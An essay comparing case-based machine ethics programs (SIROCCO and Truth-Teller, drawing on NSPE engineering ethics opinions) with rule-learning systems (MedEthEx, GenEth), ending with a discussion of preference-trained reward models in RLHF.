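Another technique is citing past cases, which the board does either to follow them or to distinguish them from the case at hand. In Case 90-5 it did both, citing Case 84-5 as an example to follow and Case 82-2 as one to distinguish. Similarly, in Case 96-10, which appears in NSPE's *Comments By One Engineer Concerning Another*, the board mentioned an earlier opinion about one engineer publicly criticising another but noted that its facts were "quite different". A citation therefore shows that the board thought a case worth comparing, but not that the two cases should have the same outcome.

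Sometimes the board groups provisions together. In NSPE's *Confidential Information*, an opinion about an engineer's report on a homeowner's foundations, it traced confidentiality to the duties to be a faithful agent and trustee and to avoid circumstances that might seem to influence the engineer's judgment. This gives a reason for confidentiality that the prohibition in Section II.1.c lacks. It also gives an engineer more provisions to check, since a question about a confidential report may be partly about loyalty.

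The board also reuses its earlier work. NSPE's *Duty to Report Safety Violations* (1989), Case 89-7, concerns a client selling an occupied 60-year-old apartment building who wants the engineer's structural report kept confidential. The engineer finds the structure sound, but the client then confides that the electrical and mechanical systems have deficiencies, according to NSPE's fuller text. The board listed six code provisions for this case, including the two that conflicted in Case 90-5.

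The old apartment building appears again in later opinions. In the opinion about faithful agents, the board found the new facts somewhat different from those of the apartment case. In another, about a structure used for storage, NSPE numbers the apartment case 97-5. This may be an error, or there may be a second case with the same opening facts. Either way, a reader who followed the citations by number alone could miss the connection with Case 89-7.

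### Precedents that no longer hold

NSPE warns in its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* that the board's opinions from before 1980 are provided only for historic purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code, the law and regulations have changed. The volumes that McLaren and Ashley consulted run from 1958 to 1996, so the warning covers more than half of those years.

The most dramatic change concerned competitive bidding, in which engineers compete for work by quoting prices. NSPE's code used to prohibit it, and the society's index still lists eleven opinions on the subject from 1960 to 1975, including ones on study contracts and aircraft rental. The US government challenged the ban under antitrust law. NSPE argued that the ban protected the public because price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering.

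On 25 April 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society. According to a notice NSPE prints with the code, a federal district court's order rescinded the ban and all opinions that interpreted its scope. Those opinions lost their force together because the provision they interpreted was unlawful, but their facts and arguments hadn't changed. A program that looked only for similar facts could therefore retrieve a rescinded opinion as readily as a valid one, unless someone had marked it.

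The ruling was about competition law, so it didn't show that every ethical concern in those opinions was mistaken. An engineer may still believe that low bids encourage careless work. NSPE could no longer prohibit its members from bidding, but it stressed afterwards that individual engineers and firms may refuse to bid and that clients don't have to ask for bids.

The year 1980 is only a rough boundary. The opinion in which the board explained its changing use of Section II.4 also discusses Case 89-7, so the board still found Case 61-8 useful at least 28 years after deciding it. More recent opinions can also differ from the current code. The page for Case 90-5 on NSPE's website prints a later and shorter version of Section II.1.a than the one the board applied. The later version requires engineers to notify the client and other appropriate authorities if someone overrules their judgment in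 circumstances that endanger "life or property".

That clause no longer contains the sentence about an engineer's primary obligation that the board relied on in Case 84-5, although public safety is still paramount elsewhere in the code. The board would surely decide Case 90-5 the same way today, since the tenants' lives were at risk. The new wording could change the outcome of a case that threatened the public's welfare but nobody's life or property. To judge whether an old opinion still applies, a reader needs to know the wording the board applied.

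### Whose judgment do the opinions record?

The NSPE president appoints the board's seven members, all licensed members of the society. All seven who signed Case 90-5 were professional engineers. The board is meant to give impartial opinions, but clients, tenants and the wider public have no seats of their own.

For years, the board's bidding opinions interpreted a rule that shielded engineers from price competition, and NSPE defended that rule in the name of public safety. Much of the board's early work concerned the business side of the profession. Of the 46 opinions that NSPE's index lists under advertising, 30 date from before 1980. Even in Case 84-5, where the board found against the engineer, it approved of the recommendation that the client pay for more supervision. The opinion may still be right, but the client might reasonably have wanted to hear from someone outside the profession.

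*Engineering Ethics as an Expert-Guided and Socially-Situated Activity* (2020) points out that under the code, engineers should work only in their areas of competence, but ethics training makes up a small part of their education, so they may not be qualified to reason about ethics. The board's members have at least had practice at it, and they know things about construction that a moral philosopher probably wouldn't.

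The board also relies on the information people submit to it, which NSPE cautions may not include all the pertinent facts. In Case 90-5, the board accepted Engineer A's belief that there was an immediate danger, whereas a court might have called a second engineer to dispute it. NSPE describes the opinion as educational, not as a judgment on specific individuals.

There are still good reasons to rely on the board. It does not always side with engineers' commercial interests. An expert witness who followed its advice in Case 90-5 would have defied the attorney who was paying for the work. The board also publishes its reasoning, so readers can see that its comparison with Case 82-2 is weak and that its conclusion holds without that comparison.

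Engineers already use the opinions, too. In *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*, Rauch (2026) observes that practitioners treat decided ethics cases as precedent. In *Your Ethics Toolbox*, Leach (2024) built a course around the code and the board's cases, which can earn engineers an hour of the continuing education credit they need for their registration. This is evidence of the board's influence, although the profession could be passing on its own oversights.

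McFarland defends the use of past judgments more generally in *Occidental Engineering Case Study*. People who face a dilemma seldom work it out from first principles, because a sound judgment requires weighing many factors and knowing from experience how different actions turn out. They do better to draw on judgments that others have already made with care. An engineer who has a week to decide whether to defy a client has little time to start from scratch, so 650 opinions are helpful even though they are imperfect.

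The board's wisdom matters less to McLaren's research than to an engineer who acts on SIROCCO's predictions. A board with a consistent bias could be just as predictable as a wise one, but the engineer needs the board to have been right.

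## How does SIROCCO find relevant cases and code provisions, and how well did it do?

SIROCCO stands for System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes. McLaren and Ashley intended it for engineers and students analysing a new ethical dilemma. The user describes the dilemma and gets back code provisions, past cases and further suggestions, but no verdict.

In an invented example, a warehouse owner hires an engineer, Nadia, to check whether the floor can carry a new machine. While there, she notices that the roof over the loading bay could fall on the workers. The owner tells her to keep this to herself, and she does. An engineer who knew the board's opinions well would think of Case 90-5, in which an attorney wanted an apartment building's defects kept secret. SIROCCO is meant to find such a case for someone who doesn't know the opinions.

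### Describing the facts

A person first has to translate the dilemma into a limited language that records the facts, the people involved in them and the order in which they happened. In plain words, Nadia's dilemma contains four facts:

1. A client hires an engineer.
2. The engineer discovers a danger to other people.
3. The client tells the engineer to keep the discovery confidential.
4. The engineer does not warn the people at risk.

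This is quite different from Truth-Teller's encoding, which lists the reasons for and against each action. Nadia can describe what happened without first knowing which duties conflict.

McLaren and Ashley call the language "limited but expressive", and these two qualities are in tension. If one person writes that a client "asked for discretion" and another that a client "demanded silence", a program can match the two facts only if both people choose the same term for them. A small vocabulary makes that more likely, but it can also erase differences that matter. A polite request for discretion, for example, puts much less pressure on an engineer than a threat of dismissal.

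To make the descriptions more consistent, McLaren and Ashley built a web tool for entering cases. They also tested how sensitive the first phase of retrieval was to small variations in how a case was described. This was worth testing early because two engineers facing the same dilemma will rarely describe it in exactly the same way, and they should still get much the same cases back.

### A quick search, then a careful one

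SIROCCO retrieves cases in two passes. The first takes little computation and looks for past cases that contain the same types of fact as the new one. It doesn't examine how the facts fit together, so it can produce misleading matches.

Suppose the collection also contained this invented case. A manufacturer hires an engineer, Omar, and tells him to keep its product designs secret. Months later Omar's colleague Lena discovers that a machine in the factory could injure the workers, and she doesn't warn them. The case shares all four types of fact with Nadia's:

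| Type of fact | Nadia's dilemma | Case 90-5 | Omar and Lena (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client hires engineer | Owner hires Nadia | Attorney hires Engineer A | Manufacturer hires Omar |
| Engineer discovers danger | Nadia | Engineer A | Lena |
| Client demands confidentiality | From Nadia, after the discovery | From Engineer A, after the discovery | From Omar, before the discovery |
| Engineer does not warn people at risk | Nadia | Engineer A | Lena |

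Both past cases share all four fact types with the new one, but only Case 90-5 is about an engineer whose client wants a danger kept secret. In the other case, nobody asked Lena to keep quiet, and Omar's secret had nothing to do with safety.

The second pass can tell the two apart because it compares the structure of the cases. It tries to map the people and events of the new case onto those of the old one, matching each person with just one other and keeping the events in a compatible order. Nadia corresponds to Engineer A throughout. In the other case, she would have to correspond to Omar when the client hires her and to Lena when she finds the danger.

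This comparison takes far more work than counting. Two cases with ten facts each allow 3,628,800 ways of pairing all the facts one to one, so it makes sense to run the counting pass first and to search the pairings selectively.

SIROCCO does this with A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial solution whose cost so far plus estimated remaining cost is lowest. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first complete solution A* selects is guaranteed to have the lowest possible cost.

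In a simplified scoring scheme, each fact in Nadia's dilemma that has no consistent partner in the past case adds one penalty point. The search estimates the penalty still to come as zero, which can never be too high. For Case 90-5, it pairs the two hirings, then the two discoveries, then the demands for confidentiality and finally the failures to warn. The total stays at zero, so the search never has to explore alternatives such as leaving the hiring unmatched, which would already add a point.

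With Omar and Lena, the search again starts by pairing the hirings, which makes Nadia correspond to Omar. This leaves the discovery unmatched, because Lena made it, and raises the total to one. The search then considers leaving the hiring unmatched, which also adds one point but lets Nadia correspond to Lena. The first option also leaves the failure to warn unmatched, and the second leaves the demand for confidentiality unmatched. The best mapping therefore has a total of two points, so Case 90-5 ranks higher.

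### From a similar case to a suggestion

Once SIROCCO has found Case 90-5, it uses the stored operationalizations, the links the board made between provisions and facts, to suggest which parts of the code Nadia should read. The board tied Section II.1.a, on public safety, to the danger facing the tenants, and Section II.1.c, on confidentiality, to what Engineer A had learned while working for the attorney. Both sets of facts have counterparts in the warehouse case, so both provisions are worth suggesting. The board also discussed Cases 84-5 and 82-2, which gives the program two more candidates.

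A useful set of suggestions for Nadia would include both provisions and Case 90-5, with a note that the board let safety override confidentiality when people were in danger. She would still have to judge whether the loading bay is dangerous enough for the same reasoning to apply.

The links also help when a match is incomplete. If Nadia had found only a leaking gutter, three of the four facts in Case 90-5 would still have a rough counterpart, and a program that copied every provision from a similar case would suggest that safety overrides confidentiality. But the board tied the override to a danger, and a leaking gutter isn't one. The recorded link would justify dropping the suggestion and giving more weight to Case 82-2, about the house with minor faults.

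### Testing the idea

McLaren set out to test whether the board's links and citations help to predict what is relevant to a new case. The test gives the program the facts of a case that the board has decided and measures how far its suggestions agree with the board's own citations, which serve as an answer key.

Agreement has two sides. Precision is the share of the program's suggestions that the board cited, and recall is the share of the board's citations that the program found. Suppose that for Case 90-5 a program suggested four past cases, including Case 84-5 but not Case 82-2. If those were the board's only two citations, precision would be one in four and recall one in two. A program could get perfect recall by suggesting every opinion ever published, which would be no help to anyone. The F-measure, a common way of combining the two, guards against this:

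F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.33. A perfect score is 1.

In McLaren's ablation, SIROCCO made better predictions than a version of itself that did not use the operationalization information. McLaren and Ashley had also reported in 2000 that SIROCCO predicted relevant principles and cases more accurately than competing approaches that lacked this information.

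The ablation is the better test of the hypothesis because the two versions of the program differ only in the information being tested. The improvement is evidence that the board's explanations contain useful information missing from a bare description of the facts.

It is less clear what that something is. McLaren's explanation, that the links show which facts make a principle relevant, may be right. The program may instead benefit from the board's citation habits. If the board usually cites two provisions together, a program that has found one can suggest the other without any information about why they belong together. Removing one kind of operationalization information at a time could distinguish between these explanations, which removing all of it at once can't do.

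McLaren also compared SIROCCO with a full-text retrieval program, which searches the words of the opinions and needs no special encoding. SIROCCO did better, and McLaren attributes this partly to its extensionally defined principles and case citations. This comparison matters more to an engineer choosing a tool, since searching the text is the obvious alternative. It is weaker evidence about principles, because the programs differed in several ways. A person had already picked out the important facts for SIROCCO and put them into standard terms, while the full-text program worked from the board's own wording.

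### What does agreement with the board show?

Reproducing the board's citations is a reasonable test of a research assistant, and later work still uses it. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics* reports that ProEthica's structured methods recovered cited precedents at 3 to 8 times the random baseline across 119 of the board's cases.

But the board's citations are an incomplete answer key. The board cites the cases it remembers and finds useful, and with hundreds of opinions to choose from, it will leave out others that are just as relevant. A program loses marks for finding one of these. It can also lose marks for finding a relevant case that came later. When the board decided Case 82-2 in 1982, it could not have cited Case 90-5, although an engineer studying Case 82-2 today should certainly read it. A score based on citations can therefore understate how useful a program's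 suggestions are.

It can also make a program look better than it is. A program that always suggested the provisions the board cites most often would partly agree with the board on many cases without comparing any facts. A baseline is therefore important, and we learn more from the ablation than from SIROCCO's score alone.

The facts in the board's opinions are also unusually tidy. The board presents them alongside its analysis, so it has good reason to include what its conclusion depends on and leave out the rest. Nadia has to describe her situation while she is still in it. She might write three sentences about the floor and mention the loading bay only in passing, or forget to say whether anyone works there. A program that does well on the board's summaries might do noticeably worse on hers.

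These tests measure retrieval, not whether SIROCCO improves anyone's ethical reasoning. Testing that would require giving some engineers or students its suggestions and others an ordinary text search, then having people grade their analyses without knowing which tool each person had used. A more accurate list might make little difference if readers ignored it, or do harm if they stopped thinking once they had read it.

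### The price of encoding by hand

SIROCCO's main practical drawback is that someone has to translate each of the board's hundreds of opinions into the case language by hand, including the facts, their order and the board's links between facts and provisions. A full-text program, by contrast, can add a new opinion as soon as the board publishes it.

The user has to do some encoding too. Nadia can type "roof danger client confidential" into a search box in a few seconds, but to use SIROCCO she must break her story into facts and find the right term for each. This may help a student by making them think about what happened and in what order, but a working engineer with an urgent problem might not have the patience.

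The person who encodes a case also makes some of the ethical judgments before the program runs. If Nadia describes the roof as a maintenance problem rather than a danger, the match with Case 90-5 becomes weaker, and the program could miss the provision she most needs. She is especially likely to do this if she hasn't yet recognised that she has a safety problem. The web tool can encourage people to describe the same facts in the same terms, but it can't identify facts they have overlooked.

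### A helper for people

McLaren designed SIROCCO to help people with ethical reasoning rather than replace them. He writes that ethical issues touch people "in a profound and fundamental way". The premises and beliefs people use are varied, not fully understood, and often involve religion. It is hard to see how a programmer could put all of these into a case language. He later planned an intelligent ethics tutor, based on one of his two programs, in which the student would still do the reasoning.

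SIROCCO leaves the verdict to the user, but that doesn't make it neutral. If it suggested to Nadia that safety may override confidentiality and showed her a case where the board had condemned an engineer's silence, she would have little doubt which decision the suggestions supported. If it left that case out, she might conclude that confidentiality was the only issue. She can check a suggestion by reading the opinion behind it, but that won't reveal relevant opinions the program missed.

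## How does comparing cases differ from inducing a principle from them?

SIROCCO would leave the decision about the warehouse roof to Nadia. MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers, would tell its user what to do. It relies on a general rule that it learned from cases on which ethicists agree, as Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, explain. (They are Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson of the Machine Ethics website and the computer scientist Chris Armen.)

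Anderson and colleagues had already programmed Bentham's utilitarianism, which only takes arithmetic. But most ethicists reject that theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. Anderson's group preferred W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger, and the group objected that this lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. They wanted MedEthEx to learn from cases how to decide which duty is stronger.

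### A patient refuses treatment

MedEthEx handles one type of dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker must decide whether to try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final.

The program uses three duties: to prevent harm (nonmaleficence), to improve the patient's quality of life (beneficence) and to respect the patient's autonomy. They come from the medical ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose fourth principle, justice, the program does not use.

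One of the published cases concerns a man with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic would almost certainly cure it, but he refuses because of long-standing religious beliefs. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction:

| Action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
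| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |

Accepting the man's decision gets +2 for autonomy because the decision is fully autonomous. He understands his situation, nobody is pressuring him, and the choice doesn't come from pain, medication or an irrational fear. If it were less than fully autonomous, accepting it would get only +1. Trying again always gets −1, since it challenges the patient but doesn't force treatment on him.

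Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept the refusal, because a patient should control what happens to his own body. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's, which gives −4, −4 and +3. The signs mean that two duties favoured trying again and autonomy favoured accepting.

### From four cases to a rule

MedEthEx learned its rule from four such cases:

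| Patient's refusal | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refuses relief from a virus's symptoms because of false rumours about the drug | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
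| 4. Refuses safe surgery for a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Swapping the two actions in each of these four positive examples produces four negative ones, in which the program must not rank the first action above the second. For the first patient, the negative example is +4, +4 and −3.

The program then uses inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The rule it found has four clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these holds:

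1. It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
2. It is worse on nonmaleficence by at most 1, on beneficence by at most 3 and on autonomy by at most 1.
3. It is better on nonmaleficence by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by at most 2.
4. It is better on beneficence by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by at most 2.

Each clause covers the training case with the same number. In plain words, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life.

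Anderson and colleagues found that giving each duty a weight and adding up the results was too crude, and two of their cases show why. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, getting the third case right requires 2*n* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *n* + *b*. The first case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*n* + 4*b*, so *a* must be more than one and a third times (*n* + *b*). No positive weights satisfy both conditions. Partial autonomy can be overridden, but full autonomy decides the case however high the stakes.

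### How much did the cases settle?

This type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and a decision that is either fully autonomous or not. In the nine cases with a fully autonomous decision, the rule's answer is always to accept. It gives these answers for the other nine:

| If the worker accepts | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
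|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The program learned from four cases and answered the other 14. Twelve of its answers follow from those four cases by common sense. For example, if a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept one with less at stake.

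The program's answers to the remaining two cases, where the patient risks harm but loses no other benefit, don't follow from the training cases. It answered "try again" because it selects clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. A rule that treated harm and lost benefit as equally important would also have fitted all four training cases. It could count one point for some harm or some lost benefit and two for severe harm or a large loss, and require another attempt when the total reached two. Under that rule, the worker would accept a refusal that risked only some harm.

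Anderson and colleagues present the learned rule as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. They count "try again" as the correct answer for a confused patient who risks harm, which is plausible. But the four training cases are equally compatible with a rule that contradicts Ross, so the support for his view comes from the researchers' judgement about that patient.

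The project also had little expert judgement to work from. The right answers came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views, according to the paper, reflected a general consensus.

### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx started with its duties and scales already defined. Its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), works them out with an ethicist, one case at a time. It begins with a rule that treats every action as equally good, then narrows the rule as cases are added.

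GenEth detects a missing feature when two cases contradict each other. Suppose an ethicist enters two cases in which drivers are speeding equally fast, and judges that an automated car should take control from the first driver but not the second. If GenEth represents the cases identically, they can't have opposite answers, so the ethicist has to find a difference. Perhaps the second driver is taking a passenger to hospital. The ethicist can then add preventing harm to people as a new feature, and GenEth adds a corresponding duty.

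To test the rules GenEth had produced, the Andersons asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the program's. At least one ethicist disagreed with the program on 11 of the questions, but a majority agreed with it on every question.

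One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without the ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

A more serious limitation is that about 60% of the questions were cases the program had trained on. Its rule reproduces the answers to those cases by design, so these questions could only show whether other ethicists shared the judgements behind the rule. Only about 11 questions tested the rule on new cases.

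The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx was built for. Anderson and colleagues had chosen medicine partly because medical ethicists agree more than those in other applied fields. Anderson and Anderson reply that an autonomous system is less likely to operate in such a sensitive area. That's fair for a robot, but MedEthEx was meant to advise people facing this dilemma.

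### What would Truth-Teller or SIROCCO return?

Truth-Teller only covers dilemmas about telling the truth, so someone would have to extend its lists of reasons and actions before it could compare the man who refuses the antibiotic with the man who refuses chemotherapy. In both cases, preventing harm is a reason for the doctor to try again, and respecting the patient's choice is a reason to accept the refusal.

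The program would probably mark the harm as more critical for the first man, because the antibiotic would save his life while chemotherapy would only extend the other man's by a few months. It would therefore find a stronger reason for the doctor to try again with the first man. MedEthEx instead advises accepting the first man's refusal and trying again with the cancer patient.

The two programs differ here because Truth-Teller has no tag for how autonomous a decision is. A person encoding the case could work around this by entering "respect a fully autonomous decision" as a reason that applies only to the first man. Truth-Teller would then report that reason as a difference between the cases, without treating it as decisive.

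SIROCCO would need a collection of medical opinions, because its engineering cases could produce a misleading match. If someone encoded the doctor as an engineer and the patient as a client, the story would resemble Case 84-5, in which the board condemned an engineer for continuing to work after a client refused to pay for a safety measure. But that client endangered other people, whereas the patient is mainly risking his own life. A reader who opened the opinion would soon notice the difference, and might understand better why the patient's refusal deserves respect.

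In a talk on machine ethics, Wallach (2007) compared what McLaren's programs do to the research a lawyer might do. He admired MedEthEx's logic but called its world a "very confined ethical universe". He also raised the possibility of using Truth-Teller and SIROCCO together, although they represent cases differently. SIROCCO could find a past case for Truth-Teller to compare with the new one, but the doctor would still have to decide what to do.

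### When a new case arrives

The two approaches differ in several practical ways:

| | Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | MedEthEx and GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| What they store | Described cases and, in SIROCCO, the board's conclusions and reasons | Scored cases and the rule learned from them |
| What the user gets | A comparison, or a list of relevant cases and provisions | The preferable action, if the rule picks one |
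| Effect of adding a case | One more case to compare or retrieve | Possibly a different rule, and different answers later |
| A case unlike any seen | Weaker matches, which the user can read and reject | An answer, if the scores satisfy a clause |
| What people can inspect | The cases and how someone encoded them | The rule and the cases behind each clause |

GenEth's driving rule, which was induced from six cases, can contradict itself in an unfamiliar one. Two of its five clauses make an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane or better at preventing harm to people, either of which is enough. Suppose a driver swerves into an empty lane to avoid a child, and the car can either take control and steer back or leave the driver alone. Taking control is preferable by the first clause and leaving the driver alone is preferable by the second, so the rule ranks each action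 above the other.

Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover every situation or every way the duties interact, but their method allows new cases to be added. An ethicist would enter the child's case, with leaving the driver alone as the right answer. The lane clause would then cover a negative example, so GenEth would tighten it, perhaps by adding that the action must not put anyone in greater danger. This correction would also apply to pedestrians, cyclists and anyone else a car might hit.

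Adding the child's case to a collection like SIROCCO's would help only when the program retrieved it and the user saw why it mattered. But a wrong answer from the ethicist would also do less damage there, because it would be one bad precedent among many cases. GenEth would build the mistake into its rule and apply it to later cases.

Some unfamiliar cases are harder to catch because they produce no contradiction. Suppose the man who refuses the antibiotic has an infection that could spread to other patients. MedEthEx's three duties concern only the patient, so his scores stay the same and the answer is still to accept his refusal. Most people would want the doctor to try at least once more to change his mind. Truth-Teller's format has a place for "affected others", which would prompt the person encoding the case to think about the other patients.

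### Should the program give a verdict?

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, start from machines that have to act. They describe a prototype in which a Nao, a small humanoid robot, reminds a patient to take medication. An overseer enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause and how soon, and how much benefit could be lost and how soon. The scores for harm and lost benefit change as time passes. At each decision, the robot uses its rule to rank the possible actions and takes one that ranks highest. A list of relevant cases would not help the robot, because waiting for someone to read it would itself be a choice.

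The Andersons also argue that a machine should be able to justify its choices. A rule makes this possible because people can identify the clause that selected an action and trace it back to the cases that produced it. This was one of their reasons for choosing inductive logic programming over support vector machines, a statistical method that provides almost no explanation for its choices.

A program can give a verdict and still be advisory, however. MedEthEx doesn't act on its verdicts, and a doctor is free to ignore them. Anderson and colleagues saw advisory programs as a sensible first step, partly because people would accept them more readily and could supply the information the programs need. When experts disagree, an advisory program can also leave the decision to its user.

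Their complaint about Ross gives another argument for verdicts, which also applies to Truth-Teller. Truth-Teller would give Victor, the inexperienced lawyer, arguments on both sides. If he wanted to keep quiet, he could dwell on the arguments for doing so, but he would find a verdict harder to ignore.

But a user can rationalise when choosing the scores. In the antibiotic case, a doctor who badly wants to try again could decide that the patient's beliefs are really an irrational fear. That lowers the autonomy score for accepting from +2 to +1, which changes the program's answer from "accept" to "try again". Whether or not the doctor sincerely believes the lower score is right, the answer depends on one number that the doctor supplies, and the program makes that judgement look more objective than it is.

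### Where the two approaches fit together

McLaren's objection that abstract principles are hard to apply by deduction is relevant to this scoring step. MedEthEx's rule can be applied deductively, since an automatic theorem prover can derive the answer from the scores. But "fully autonomous" is the kind of abstract term McLaren has in mind. Is a religious conviction long-standing, for example, if the patient converted three months ago? MedEthEx's interface includes questions based on ethicists' knowledge to help with this, but someone still has to decide how the answers fit the patient.

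Anderson and Anderson hold that people need rules because it is difficult or impossible to define which actions are preferable by listing every instance. This claim and McLaren's support for extensional definitions concern different steps. The Andersons want a rule for weighing duties once someone has scored them, while McLaren wants cases to show what a principle means when someone applies it to particular facts. A hospital could use both. Past cases could help a doctor judge whether the recent convert's refusal is fully autonomous, and a learned rule could then balance that judgement against the likely harm.

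The two pairs of researchers still disagree about the weighing. The Andersons want to distil what is ethically relevant into a short rule, and they reject case-based reasoning because it wouldn't produce one. McLaren and Ashley think the details that such a rule leaves out are often the reason to look at cases. The example of the contagious patient supports their view, because the missing detail changes the answer. The robot example supports the Andersons' view, because the robot has to act even when no one is available to compare cases.

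The work could be divided according to whether ethicists agree. The Andersons insist that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. That would leave contested cases to people, who could use something like SIROCCO. But it is hard to decide how much agreement is enough. In GenEth's test, the Andersons counted a majority as a consensus and so found one on all 28 questions. If they had required all five ethicists to agree with the program, they would have found one on 17.

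## How does comparing expert cases differ from training a reward model on preferences?

MedEthEx learned its rule from four cases that people had scored one duty at a time. Scoring cases this way would be far too slow for training a language model, which has to answer questions on almost any subject. Developers instead use people's choices between answers to train a reward model, which then scores answers.

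### From choices to scores

The people who make these choices are called annotators, and the whole method is called reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF). When several annotators judge the same outputs, the developers combine their judgments before training the reward model (Coyne, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026).

The most common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

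P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the option the person chose.

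Suppose 100 raters read about Victor, the inexperienced lawyer, and 70 prefer the answer "tell the client" to "keep quiet". The average penalty depends on the gap between the two scores:

| Score gap | Predicted share preferring disclosure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.727 |

The penalty is lowest when the prediction matches the actual share, at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In practice a reward model is a neural network that fits all its comparisons at once, so Victor's gap might differ somewhat. Fitting them together also lets the model score answers that nobody has compared.

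The gap would be 0.85 whatever reasons the raters had. Some of the 70 might care about the client's right to know, some might expect Victor to mishandle the transaction, and some might just like how the answer was worded. The gap would also be 0.85 if 70 of 100 people preferred one birthday message to another, even though that choice hardly matters.

A ranking also leaves out how much better one answer is than another. If everyone prefers answer A to answer B, B could be slightly worse or disastrous. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training on preferences alone can leave a model far from the best achievable, even with unlimited data and computing power and no errors in the choices.

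### Experts can choose too

Experts can also label outputs for a reward model, so the use of experts alone does not set SIROCCO apart. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models, offered experts $250 an hour to label outputs. For general questions they compared two responses, and in specialist subjects they checked whether a response was fully correct.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review could vote on pairs of answers without explaining its votes. A reward model trained on those votes would learn from expert judgments, but not from the kind of discussion that makes Case 90-5 useful. Crowdworkers could write down the reasons for their preferences.

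Developers also differ in how much they leave to their annotators. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers said openly that they were aligning an early model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" mean, according to a company statement quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

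In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as judges of 200 conversations in which one person offered another support. They used 21 questions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

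A language model tended to agree most with experts on the questions where the experts agreed most with one another, with a correlation of 0.67. For crowdworkers the correlation was only 0.17, so they often disagreed with the experts even on questions the experts found clear. This is evidence that crowds can miss things that trained people see, at least in empathic communication, which is a skill people can study. It doesn't show that ethicists have a similar advantage in judging right and wrong.

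Experts can also disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers that language models had given to people with invented mental health problems. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most damage.

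The two studies use different statistics, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But Kumar's experts also agreed much less when a question required interpretation, as ethical questions often do. Their median agreement was 0.77 on whether someone gave practical advice and 0.29 on whether a response communicated understanding of the other person's feelings.

### A choice with its reason attached

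Two raters who both want Victor to speak up may disagree if the facts change. Suppose the client already knows that Victor has never handled such a transaction. A rater who cared about the client's right to know would no longer object to Victor's silence, but one who feared that Victor would mishandle the transaction might still want him to raise the matter. Because their original choices were identical, a reward model trained on those choices cannot predict this disagreement.

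Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether recording reasons helps. They trained reward models to prefer a simulated robot that picked up the larger of two cubes. During training the larger cube was always red, so a model could fit every choice using colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

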